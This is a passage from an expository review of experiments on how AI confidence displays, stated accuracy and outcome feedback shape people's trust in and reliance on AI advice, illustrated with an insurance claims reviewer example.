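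Halfway through, a screen showed how many of the first 20 dates the participant and the model had each predicted correctly. The model's result was always 16, or 80%. Before this screen, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 1.4% afterwards. Before the feedback, people who had read 90% or 95% generally followed the model more than those who had read 60%, 70% or nothing, so people told 70% followed it little more than people given no figure. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, though this is weak evidence about decisions with serious stakes.

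The second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's results in the first half. When the model got all 20 dates right, people who had read a stated figure of 90% still followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it got only 11 right, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect.

In the third experiment, 1,042 people were told that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Observed accuracy affected how often they followed the model in the second half, whichever figure they had been told. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even when the model had got only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that this differs from the second experiment because the gap between 50% and 90% is wider than that between 60% and 90%.

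People are right to revise their opinion of a model after seeing 20 results, but how much they should revise it depends on what those results are. An observed accuracy of 80% is a poor reason to dismiss a stated 90%, because a model that is right 90% of the time can easily do that badly over 20 cases by chance. The same model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases, so anyone who sees that result has good reason to think the stated figure doesn't apply to the cases in front of them.

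An AI's accuracy may change, even after a very good or very bad start. In the second half of the third experiment, the model's predictions were the same for everyone, and 80% of them were correct. People who had seen the model perform poorly in the first half and people who had seen it perform perfectly were therefore reacting to a difference in accuracy that no longer existed.

People also seem to judge a model against themselves. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that people tended to trust the model more after the feedback if it had done better than they had. The exception was a model that had fallen far short of its stated accuracy, which suggests that overstating a useful model's accuracy can lead some people to stop using it.

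### Believing a prediction and following it

Rechkemmer and Yin used the same speed-dating task in their experiment on displayed confidence and accuracy. Low confidence scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 and high ones from 0.8 to 1. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got 11 or 19 of the first 20 predictions right. After each final answer, participants estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be correct.

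The table shows the share of the variation between people that each kind of information explained before feedback, among those whose model got 11 of the first 20 dates right. The figures come from Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis.

| Measure | Displayed confidence | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that individual predictions were correct | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| How often the final answer agreed with the model | 0.3% | 0.7% |
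| How often people switched to the model's answer | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Self-reported trust in the model | 0.0% | 3.5% |

Displayed confidence had a large effect on belief and almost none on the other three measures. Stated accuracy had a smaller effect on belief but detectable effects on all four. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised belief by 2.7 percentage points and switching by 5.5.

After feedback, displayed confidence still affected belief in the predictions but had no reliable effect on trust or on whether people followed them. Observed accuracy had a larger effect than confidence on every measure except belief.

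High confidence scores raised belief more when the stated accuracy was high, although the evidence for this was clear in only one half of the sample. Reviewers may therefore give more weight to a 95% confidence score beside a recommendation if they already think well of the system.

One reason people can believe a prediction more without following it more may be that a yes-or-no decision depends only on whether their belief is above or below a threshold. Suppose the reviewer wants to refuse a claim, the system recommends payment, and wrongly refusing would be as bad as wrongly paying. She should then follow the system if she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. Raising her estimate from 60% to 67% wouldn't change her decision, but raising it from 45% to 52% would. A rise of 7 points, about the size of the effect in the experiment, therefore matters only in the few cases near the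 threshold.

The way the researchers measured belief may also have played a part. Participants reported it from 0 to 1 just after seeing the model's score on the same scale, so some may simply have stayed close to that number. That would explain why confidence changed belief much more than stated accuracy did but didn't affect decisions more.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found a similar split between perceived accuracy and trust in a small study of advice on meals for people with diabetes. The study tested six kinds of decision support, with 18 people in each group. In the group that saw the AI's confidence levels, average ratings of the AI's accuracy rose from 5.0 to 5.7 over the session (p = 0.039). Trust fell from 5.2 to 5.0, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.206).

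This is weak evidence that the confidence levels caused the rise. Participants gave their ratings before and after 20 questions, and in between they learned other things about the AI and saw an estimate of their own confidence. The researchers also ran 30 such tests, one for each of five ratings in six groups, and one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. With only 18 people, the lack of a significant change in trust doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

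### Scores that differ from case to case

Rechkemmer and Yin showed each participant only high confidence scores or only low ones, so the scores worked much like a second statement about the model's overall accuracy. This design may have hidden the main benefit of displaying confidence, which is to help people choose which advice to question.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested scores that varied between cases. They had 272 people predict whether someone earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, education and working hours. A control group worked alone, and four other groups saw an AI's prediction for each case. One of these groups saw only the prediction. Each of the other three also saw one more figure, which was the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy on similar people. Everyone completed 10 practice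 cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

The last display shows users how often the AI was right on similar cases, which the interpretable confidence measures described earlier do not calculate. Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to group people by where the AI tended to make mistakes. A user might then see that the AI's accuracy was 80% overall and 82.5% for people like the one on the screen.

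| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The two groups with case-by-case information did significantly better than the people who worked alone, while the other two groups did not. But the researchers recruited the control group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and their main analysis doesn't test whether people with confidence scores did better than people with predictions only. The gap between those two groups is 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 40.

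Participants who knew the AI was 80% accurate had about 31% higher odds of following its predictions than those who saw only the predictions, but the two groups scored almost the same. People who worked alone got 78% right, nearly matching the AI, so following it more often couldn't help much unless participants chose the right times to follow it.

Case-by-case information helped people choose when to follow the AI only if it was accurate. Behzad and colleagues gave half of the AI's errors low confidence scores and half misleadingly high ones. People who saw these scores were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors than people who saw only predictions, and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. People who instead saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases behaved much like those who saw confidence scores, with no significant differences between the two groups.

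Displayed confidence can therefore change what people do, not just what they believe, when it varies between cases. However, the two experiments also differ in other ways. Behzad and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, so their participants could learn how reliable the scores were.

### Learning to correct a misleading display

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether users can learn to correct for a badly calibrated display. They gave 200 people 50 practice trials, taking about nine minutes in total, in which to learn whether the AI was right more often when its score was high. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants couldn't learn this because they received feedback only once, as a total.

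In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. In fact, each colour had the same number of dots, so watching them didn't help and the confidence score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answer would be correct about 50% of the time.

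Each participant saw one of four kinds of display. The typical scores below are calculated from the distributions the researchers used, before rounding.

| Display | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
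| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident and underconfident displays did as well as people with the standard one. Those with the overconfident display had, in effect, learned to treat a displayed confidence of 50% as a sign that the AI could be wrong. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten trials they accepted 19%, while accepting 92% of its correct answers.

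The reversed display was much harder. People started below chance because they took high scores as a good sign. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of them as non-learners, meaning they did not exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The 44% is probably a slight underestimate, since someone who guesses on every trial has about a 13% chance of exceeding 60%.

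### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model in which each person converts the displayed confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

log(c/(1−c)) is the log-odds of c, which is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers belief at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly belief follows the score. If someone's belief always equals the score, b = 0 and w = 1. If w = 0, she ignores the scores, and if w is negative, her belief falls as the score rises.

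The researchers estimated that people started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. For a displayed 90%, the log-odds are 2.20, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is a belief of about 89%. For a displayed 30%, the log-odds are −0.85 and the result is 0.02, or a belief of about 50%. A person with these starting values takes high scores almost literally but trusts recommendations with low scores more than she should.

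After each trial, the person compares her belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the prediction error. Both numbers then move in proportion to it:

$$b_{new} = b + \alpha\,(g - v)$$

$$w_{new} = w + \alpha\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts her judgment of the AI. Li and Steyvers let α differ between b and w, and between trials where the AI was right and those where it was wrong. This example uses 0.18 for every case.

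Suppose the AI displays 90% and is wrong. The person's belief that it would be right was 89%, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Her baseline trust falls from 0.60 to 0.44, and her sensitivity falls from 0.69 to 0.34. The next time the AI displays 90%, her belief is about 76.5%. If the AI had been right, her belief would have risen by only about one percentage point, because she already expected it to be right. With these values, it takes six correct answers in a row at 90% to bring her belief back to its level before the error.

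This one confident mistake makes her less wary of low scores as well as less trusting of high ones. Because her sensitivity has fallen, her belief in advice marked 30% rises from 50% to 54%.

An error at 50% confidence has a milder effect. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so sensitivity stays the same and only baseline trust falls. Her belief in advice marked 50% would drop from about 65% to 62%.

The fitted learning rates differed widely from 0.18. With the overconfident display, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident display, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). People adjusted more when the outcome contradicted the level of confidence the display conveyed. By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident display, so people would take a displayed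 50% to mean about a 13% chance of being right.

With the reversed display, people who learned ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, and people who didn't ended at 0.01. The non-learners had stopped treating high scores as a good sign but hadn't discovered that they were a bad one. Li and Steyvers point out that the learners' sensitivity changed about 30 times faster than the non-learners' after the AI's errors. This explains less than it seems to, because Li and Steyvers had grouped people by whether they learned, and a model of learning will naturally give higher rates to those who did.

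The model matches 75% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing, so it describes the general course of learning better than any one decision. But it implies that correcting an overconfident display can mislead people who have learned to discount its scores. Suppose a reviewer has used such a system for months and reads its scores like the average participant at the end of the experiment. If the developer then fixes the calibration without telling her, she will take a calibrated 60% to mean about 32%. She may reject good advice until she has seen enough outcomes to stop discounting the scores.

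### How far this carries over to real oversight

These results are encouraging about people's ability to learn, but the task made learning unusually easy because the AI's scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, and the distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.998. Yona and colleagues found much lower AUROCs for language models. At those values, the scores for right and wrong answers overlap heavily, and a user would need to see many more results to notice that a display was overconfident.

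Participants also had no evidence of their own. A reviewer can read the invoice and look at the photographs, so she can catch an error that the confidence score misses. But she also has to learn when her own judgement is better than the system's. The experiment doesn't show how people combine the two.

The most important difference is probably immediate feedback after every trial, which people who oversee AI systems seldom get. If the reviewer approves a fraudulent claim, she may never find out. If she refuses a valid one, she may find out only if the customer appeals, perhaps months later. In the model, b and w change only when an outcome arrives, so a reviewer who gets no outcomes would keep her starting values and go on treating a displayed 30% as a 50% chance. One who hears only about appeals would learn from an unrepresentative set of claims.

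### What outcome feedback does to trust

Outcome feedback doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared it with explanations of the AI's predictions in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the probability that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors mattered most to the AI in general, others saw which factors mattered for that couple, and the rest saw no explanation. Three of the six groups learned the actual outcome after each final estimate.

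The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate divided by the gap between her first estimate and the AI's. If she first says 40%, the AI says 80% and she changes her answer to 60%, the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. A weight above 1 means she went past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means she moved away from it.

Outcome feedback led people to give more weight to the AI's advice. Explanations had a smaller effect that wasn't robust. Both improved the accuracy of people's final estimates only modestly. Although the AI was better than people at this task, feedback increased their accuracy less than it increased their trust.

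Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made people more likely both to overshoot the AI's estimate and to move away from it. When people had followed the AI and its estimate turned out to be worse than their own first guess, they trusted it much less on later couples and often went against its advice.

This reaction is understandable, but it penalizes the AI for bad luck. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of a second date and the participant says 40%. Even if 70% is right, three in ten such couples won't want a second date, and in those cases the participant's 40% will look better. A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a probability was good. A summary over many cases, such as how often advice marked 70% turned out to be right, would be much more informative than a stream of individual results.

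### Judging a system without outcomes

According to Ahn and colleagues, Lu and Yin found that people without feedback often judge a model by how frequently it agrees with them. Agreement is some evidence of the model's accuracy, since two good judges will usually agree, but it also depends on the person's own accuracy.

Suppose the reviewer would decide 80% of claims correctly on her own, the system gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. There are only two possible decisions, so they agree when both are right (72% of claims) or both are wrong (2%), for a total of 74%. If she treats agreement as accuracy, she will think the system is less accurate than she is. A system that got only 80% right but made exactly the same mistakes as she does would always agree with her and seem perfect, although it could never correct her.

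A system's ordinary messages may not help people spot its errors either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), participants viewed recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. When participants could read the AI's usual reply but couldn't see the piece it had chosen, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements. Their judgements of whether a placement was correct had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

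People can misjudge an AI's performance even when they can see whether each output is correct. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection task, the system's accuracy stayed at 80%, but participants' estimates of it fell over three rounds. Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also had to correct the mistakes by deleting and redrawing the boxes around faces. Those who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse. Whether participants believed the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

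The effect of corrections on other measures is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback in such a task lowers both trust and perceived accuracy. But among the 107 people in this experiment, the difference in estimated accuracy between the two kinds of feedback narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in trust was not significant. An earlier study by the same group had found both effects. If corrections do make errors more memorable, a reviewer who corrects an AI's mistakes all day may underrate it, while a manager who sees only the approved claims has little to remind him that it makes mistakes.

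## Does displayed confidence help people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

Even a reviewer who judges the system's accuracy well also has to judge her own. When she and the system disagree, and wrongly following it would be as bad as wrongly rejecting it, she should follow it if its answer is more likely to be right than hers, and otherwise keep her own. Displayed confidence gives her an estimate of the system's chance of being right, but not of hers. It can improve her decisions only if the system is more likely to be right on some claims and she is on others, and she can tell which are which.

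### Which reviewers can gain

Two reviewers at the insurance office would each decide 800 of the 1,000 claims correctly without help. Reviewer A does worse on the claims that are hard for the system, while Reviewer B does equally well on those claims and the rest.

| Claims decided correctly | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the 800 claims marked 95% | 680 (85%) | 640 (80%) |
| Alone, on the 200 claims marked 70% | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
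| Alone, on all claims | 800 | 800 |
| Always following the system | 900 | 900 |
| Following it at 95%, own judgement at 70% | 880 | 920 |

The display helps reviewer B get 20 more claims right, because it shows her when not to follow the system. Reviewer A would get 20 fewer right if she used it the same way. Reviewer A is right on only 60% of the claims where the system is unsure, so a low confidence score doesn't justify overruling it.

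Reviewer A can still gain if she knows which kinds of claims she judges well. Suppose 50 of the 200 uncertain claims involve burst pipes, and she used to be a plumber. She gets 45 of these right, but only 75 of the other 150. If the system is right on 70% of both kinds, she should overrule it on pipes and follow it on the rest, which brings the total correct to 910. To benefit from a confidence display, a user therefore needs errors that are complementary to the system's, meaning that she tends to be right where it is wrong, and she needs to know roughly where that happens.

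Disagreement is also evidence about whether the system is right. If reviewer A's errors on the claims marked 95% are unrelated to the system's, the system is right only 77% of the time when they disagree. She should still follow it, since it is right on 95% of these claims and she is right on 85%. But the decision is less clear-cut than it looks on the screen, because the 95% also covers the claims on which she and the system agree.

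### More selective reliance, same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that people can respond sensibly to confidence scores without making better decisions. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using eight details such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, participants made a prediction in each of 40 more cases, then chose between their own answer and an AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as a count, such as 8 times out of 10.

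Participants who saw no confidence scores chose the AI's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently somewhat less often when it was below 60%. This held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But the final decisions of participants who saw scores were no more accurate than those of participants who didn't.

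The participants were in reviewer A's position. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. When the AI was unsure, their own answers were still no better than its advice. When it was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so their greater willingness to follow it had little effect.

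Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of their participants an advantage by pairing them with an AI that didn't use marital status, the most informative detail. These participants knew they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference. However, marital status added little to the AI's accuracy, which was 83% without it and 84% with it in the developers' tests. An expert with more useful information that the model lacks might have done better.

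The experiment had only 36 people in each half, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Behzad and colleagues did find that people who saw confidence for each case scored higher in a similar income task, where people working alone were almost as accurate as the AI. That fits the comparison rule, since people who roughly match the AI overall are more likely to beat it on some kinds of case.

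### What happens when confidence misleads

A confidence score can be high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. To see how people react to this, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working on their own answered only about 26% correctly.

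Fregosi and colleagues call advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated in the opposite cases. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw calibrated advice (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points after they saw miscalibrated advice (0 to 4).

They also report two ratios. Automation bias compares how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice with how often they keep the right answer. Conservatism bias compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they correct it.

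$$AB = \frac{\text{Odds}(\text{first right, advice wrong, final wrong})}{\text{Odds}(\text{first right, advice wrong, final right})}$$

$$CB = \frac{\text{Odds}(\text{first wrong, advice right, final wrong})}{\text{Odds}(\text{first wrong, advice right, final right})}$$

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose people receive wrong advice 100 times and had the right answer beforehand in 30 of those cases. If they give up the right answer 10 times and keep it 20 times, the odds are 10/90 and 20/80, and the automation bias is their ratio, 0.44. A value of 1 would mean that people gave up the right answer as often as they kept it.

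| Advice | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Appropriate reliance | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 0.43 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| "Calibrated" | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 2.21 |
| "Miscalibrated" | 0.46 | 6.29 | 0.25 | 2.09 |

The most striking figures are for conservatism bias. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it far more often than they corrected it. The 5.96 is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the frequencies. If about three quarters of first answers were wrong, as in the pilot study, people kept a wrong answer roughly three times as often as they corrected one. When the AI was right and expressed high confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it. High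 confidence also led more people to switch from right answers to wrong ones, but a clear majority of those who had been right kept their answers.

### What the puzzle study measured

The word "calibrated" is misleading here because calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. The insurer's original display is exactly calibrated, yet this study would count 180 of its 1,000 recommendations as miscalibrated: the 40 errors marked 95% and the 140 correct recommendations marked 70%. Fregosi and colleagues varied whether confidence was high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong, which is discrimination. An AI whose every answer was "calibrated" in their sense would discriminate perfectly. The gap between 20 points and 2 therefore doesn't estimate how much an office would gain if its developer corrected the percentages.

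The definition also makes some of the results repeat each other. Wrong advice counts as calibrated only if its confidence is low, and as miscalibrated only if its confidence is high. The automation bias for "calibrated" and low-confidence advice (0.14 for both) therefore comes from the same answers, as does the bias for "miscalibrated" and high-confidence advice (0.46 for both). Both comparisons report the single finding that people follow wrong advice more often when it comes with high confidence.

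The study also doesn't show whether displaying confidence was better than hiding it, because everyone saw a label. Only 8 of the 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether the AI's answer was right, so taking them at face value was close to tossing a coin. People who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 50%, nearly twice what the pilot group scored alone.

All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles may explain part of the pattern. If confidence were the only influence, automation bias at medium confidence should fall between its values at low and high confidence. It was lower than both, although the difference from low confidence is small enough to be due to chance.

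The score for appropriate reliance needs some care too. It adds up the shares of four kinds of case:

- the advice is wrong and the person's final answer is right
- the advice is right and the person corrects a wrong answer
- the person and the AI are both right from the start, and the person becomes more confident
- the person and the AI are both wrong throughout, and the person becomes less confident

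The last two scores can rise when people's confidence changes but their decisions don't. For example, a label that makes people feel surer when they already agree with correct advice will raise these scores, even if it never helps anyone accept good advice or reject bad advice.

Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. On average, they rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points higher than low-confidence advice, but "calibrated" advice only 0.12 points higher than "miscalibrated" advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatches between confidence and correctness. That is possible, but people can sometimes see whether a proposed answer to a puzzle works, and this alone could make right answers seem more useful. Either way, a developer who chose a display by its usefulness ratings would be tempted to raise the confidence scores.

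Fregosi and colleagues discuss work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy. The comparison rule may explain this. If people often reject advice that is better than their own judgement, making them accept more of it will help on average. But they will also accept more of the errors, which would hurt reviewer B on the claims where she should overrule the system. Fregosi and colleagues object to overstating confidence in high-stakes work, and they seem right about a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

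### Accepting more or choosing better

Confidence labels can change how readily people accept advice without making them better at separating good advice from bad. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measured the two effects separately. 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with a decision aid that recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, each recommendation was labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60% accuracy. The other 64 saw no label.

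The analysis uses signal detection theory, which needs only two proportions. H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and F is the share of incorrect advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong. Bias (c) measures how readily they accept advice, whether right or wrong, and a lower value means they accept more.

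Students who saw confidence labels did not differ detectably from the others in sensitivity, bias, decision time, workload or trust. Yet they clearly used the labels, accepting less advice, both right and wrong, on missions marked "somewhat confident" than on missions marked "highly confident". They also took longer on the "somewhat confident" missions and found the work harder. Bias shifted strongly with the label, while sensitivity did not change significantly. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* explains that the two labels were equally common, so higher acceptance under one roughly cancelled lower acceptance under the other.

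A shift in bias can still be the right response, because a person should be warier of advice that is wrong 40% of the time than of advice that is wrong 10% of the time. But the possible gain is small, as illustrated by a hypothetical student whose sensitivity stays at 1.28.

| Her policy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores labels, 200 missions | 90% | 50% | 160 |
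| "Highly confident", 100 missions | 95% | 64% | 89 |
| "Somewhat confident", 100 missions | 80% | 33% | 75 |

By adjusting to the labels, she makes 164 correct decisions instead of 160. Even if she adjusted perfectly, she would reach only about 165. An experiment with groups of 67 and 64 people could easily miss a gain this small.

Confidence labels can help more when low confidence marks advice that is worse than the person's own judgement. The paper contrasts its results with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which a system advised pilots on dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good policy. Some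 pilots reported doing this, which meant they also rejected low-confidence advice that was right.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, found a similar trade-off in the first of three studies, in which 94 people predicted incomes with advice from a well-calibrated AI. Compared with people who saw only the AI's predictions, those who also saw its confidence made fewer wrong decisions when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The trade-off may be worthwhile for an office that cares mainly about catching errors, but it is not evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

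### Advisers better and worse than the user

Whether a confidence display helps may also depend on how good the system is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people identify objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each worked with one of three AI classifiers: one worse than people on average, one about as good, and one better. Some participants saw only the AI's first choice. Others saw every category it rated plausible, with darker green showing higher confidence.

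| Classifier | Effect of the display on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good | No significant effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

Displaying confidence has a modest effect on accuracy. Someone who would be right 80% of the time without the display would be right about 75% of the time with it if the advice came from the worst classifier, and 82% if it came from the best. In every group, people's final answers were more accurate on average than their first ones, so even the worst classifier with the display was better than no advice.

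When people saw the best classifier's confidence, they changed their answers less often but were right more often, so they seem to have chosen better which advice to accept. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the display let confident participants see when the AI was unsure and keep their own answers. With the worst classifier, the display made people change their answers more often, and they were less accurate.

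The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. It therefore doesn't show that only good systems should display their confidence. A weak system with well-calibrated scores might be quite useful, since its low scores would show people when to ignore it. The study of coloured dots showed that people can learn to correct for some misleading displays, and participants in this experiment were told the right answer after every image. But they had to learn from 16 shades of green instead of a single number.

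Besides confidence, the display also showed the AI's second and third choices, much as a prediction set does. Any change to a person's first answer counted as a switch, even if the new answer wasn't the AI's top choice, so some of the extra switching with the weaker classifiers may have come from people picking one of the alternatives. A fairer test would show both groups the same options and vary only the shading.

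### Does self-confidence follow the AI's confidence?

The comparison also requires people to estimate their own accuracy, which they can do to some extent. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants were more accurate on questions where they felt more confident, with a within-person correlation of 0.48. This can help people decide when to overrule advice, although someone could show the same correlation and still be far too confident throughout.

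In the same experiment, people with AI help were slightly more confident on average than people without it. If the AI's displayed confidence can influence how sure people feel about their own answers, the two confidence levels being compared are no longer independent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 people who made three rounds of 40 income predictions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its displayed confidence averaged 80.4%.

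In the second round, participants' average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's 80.4% (the gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations). In the third, it moved back slightly but was still closer than at the start (by 0.30 standard deviations). Participants' accuracy did not change significantly. Whether the AI gave advice, shared the decision or decided while the person watched made no detectable difference.

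Immediate feedback on whether each answer was right weakened the effect. Participants who received it moved less in the second round, and by the third they no longer differed significantly from where they began. This makes sense, since people who regularly see their own mistakes have a better guide to their accuracy than the AI's confidence, but a reviewer who rarely learns how her claims turned out does not.

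The harm depends on how accurate the person is. Participants were right on about 64% of the questions they answered alone. Someone with that accuracy who comes to feel 80% sure is overconfident by 16 points. If she then sees a well-calibrated recommendation marked 75% confident, she will keep her own answer, though the system's is more likely to be right. Someone who is right 80% of the time would be better calibrated after the same shift.

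Li and colleagues worry that close alignment would make it impossible to tell which cases each party is better at, but their main measure doesn't show this. Participants stated their confidence in each answer before they saw the AI's confidence for that case, and the researchers compared averages over whole rounds. People's general level of confidence changed, but they may still have felt surer about easy cases than hard ones, which is the knowledge reviewer A needs to pick out her burst pipes.

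Practice could also explain some of the change in people's self-confidence. The design can't rule this out, because every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence and nobody worked alone for all three rounds. An AI with an average confidence of 60% would be a much better test, because people's self-confidence should then fall towards it if the AI is causing the change.

### Does better self-knowledge improve reliance?

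People who misjudge their own accuracy can lose the benefit of a perfectly calibrated display. Suppose reviewer A believes she is right on 80% of the claims marked 70%, but is actually right on 60%. She overrules the system on these claims, and the office gets 880 claims right instead of 900. If reviewer B makes the opposite mistake, believing she is right on 60% when she is actually right on 80%, she follows the system on all of these claims, and the office gets 20 fewer right than it could have.

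Self-confidence seems to affect how much advice people accept. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff each judged two lists of six suggested changes to a rota, and those who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions. The study did not establish whether the suggestions they rejected were bad.

In their first study, Ma and colleagues found that people with poorly calibrated self-confidence tended to over-rely on the AI more (a correlation of 0.34) and also to under-rely on it more (0.40). A lack of skill could produce both correlations, which weakens the evidence that self-confidence is important. They counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. People who are bad at the task will give more wrong answers of both kinds, and they are also likely to be overconfident.

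Their second study tested three ways to make people's confidence better match their accuracy, among 241 people working without an AI. One group had to explain why their prediction might be wrong before saying how sure they were. Another could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. A third group started with 20 extra predictions and received feedback, including a chart that compared their confidence with their accuracy. Explaining and feedback improved calibration compared with a control group, but betting did not. Explaining was also more mentally demanding.

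People in the control group had the least appropriate self-confidence, but they rated it as more appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration had improved rated theirs. A reviewer who has never compared her confidence with her results may therefore see no reason to do so.

For their third study, Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method and added a well-calibrated AI that displayed its confidence. They compared 57 people who had received feedback training with 60 who had not. When the trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They under-relied on the AI less, and both their first and final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance was not significantly lower.

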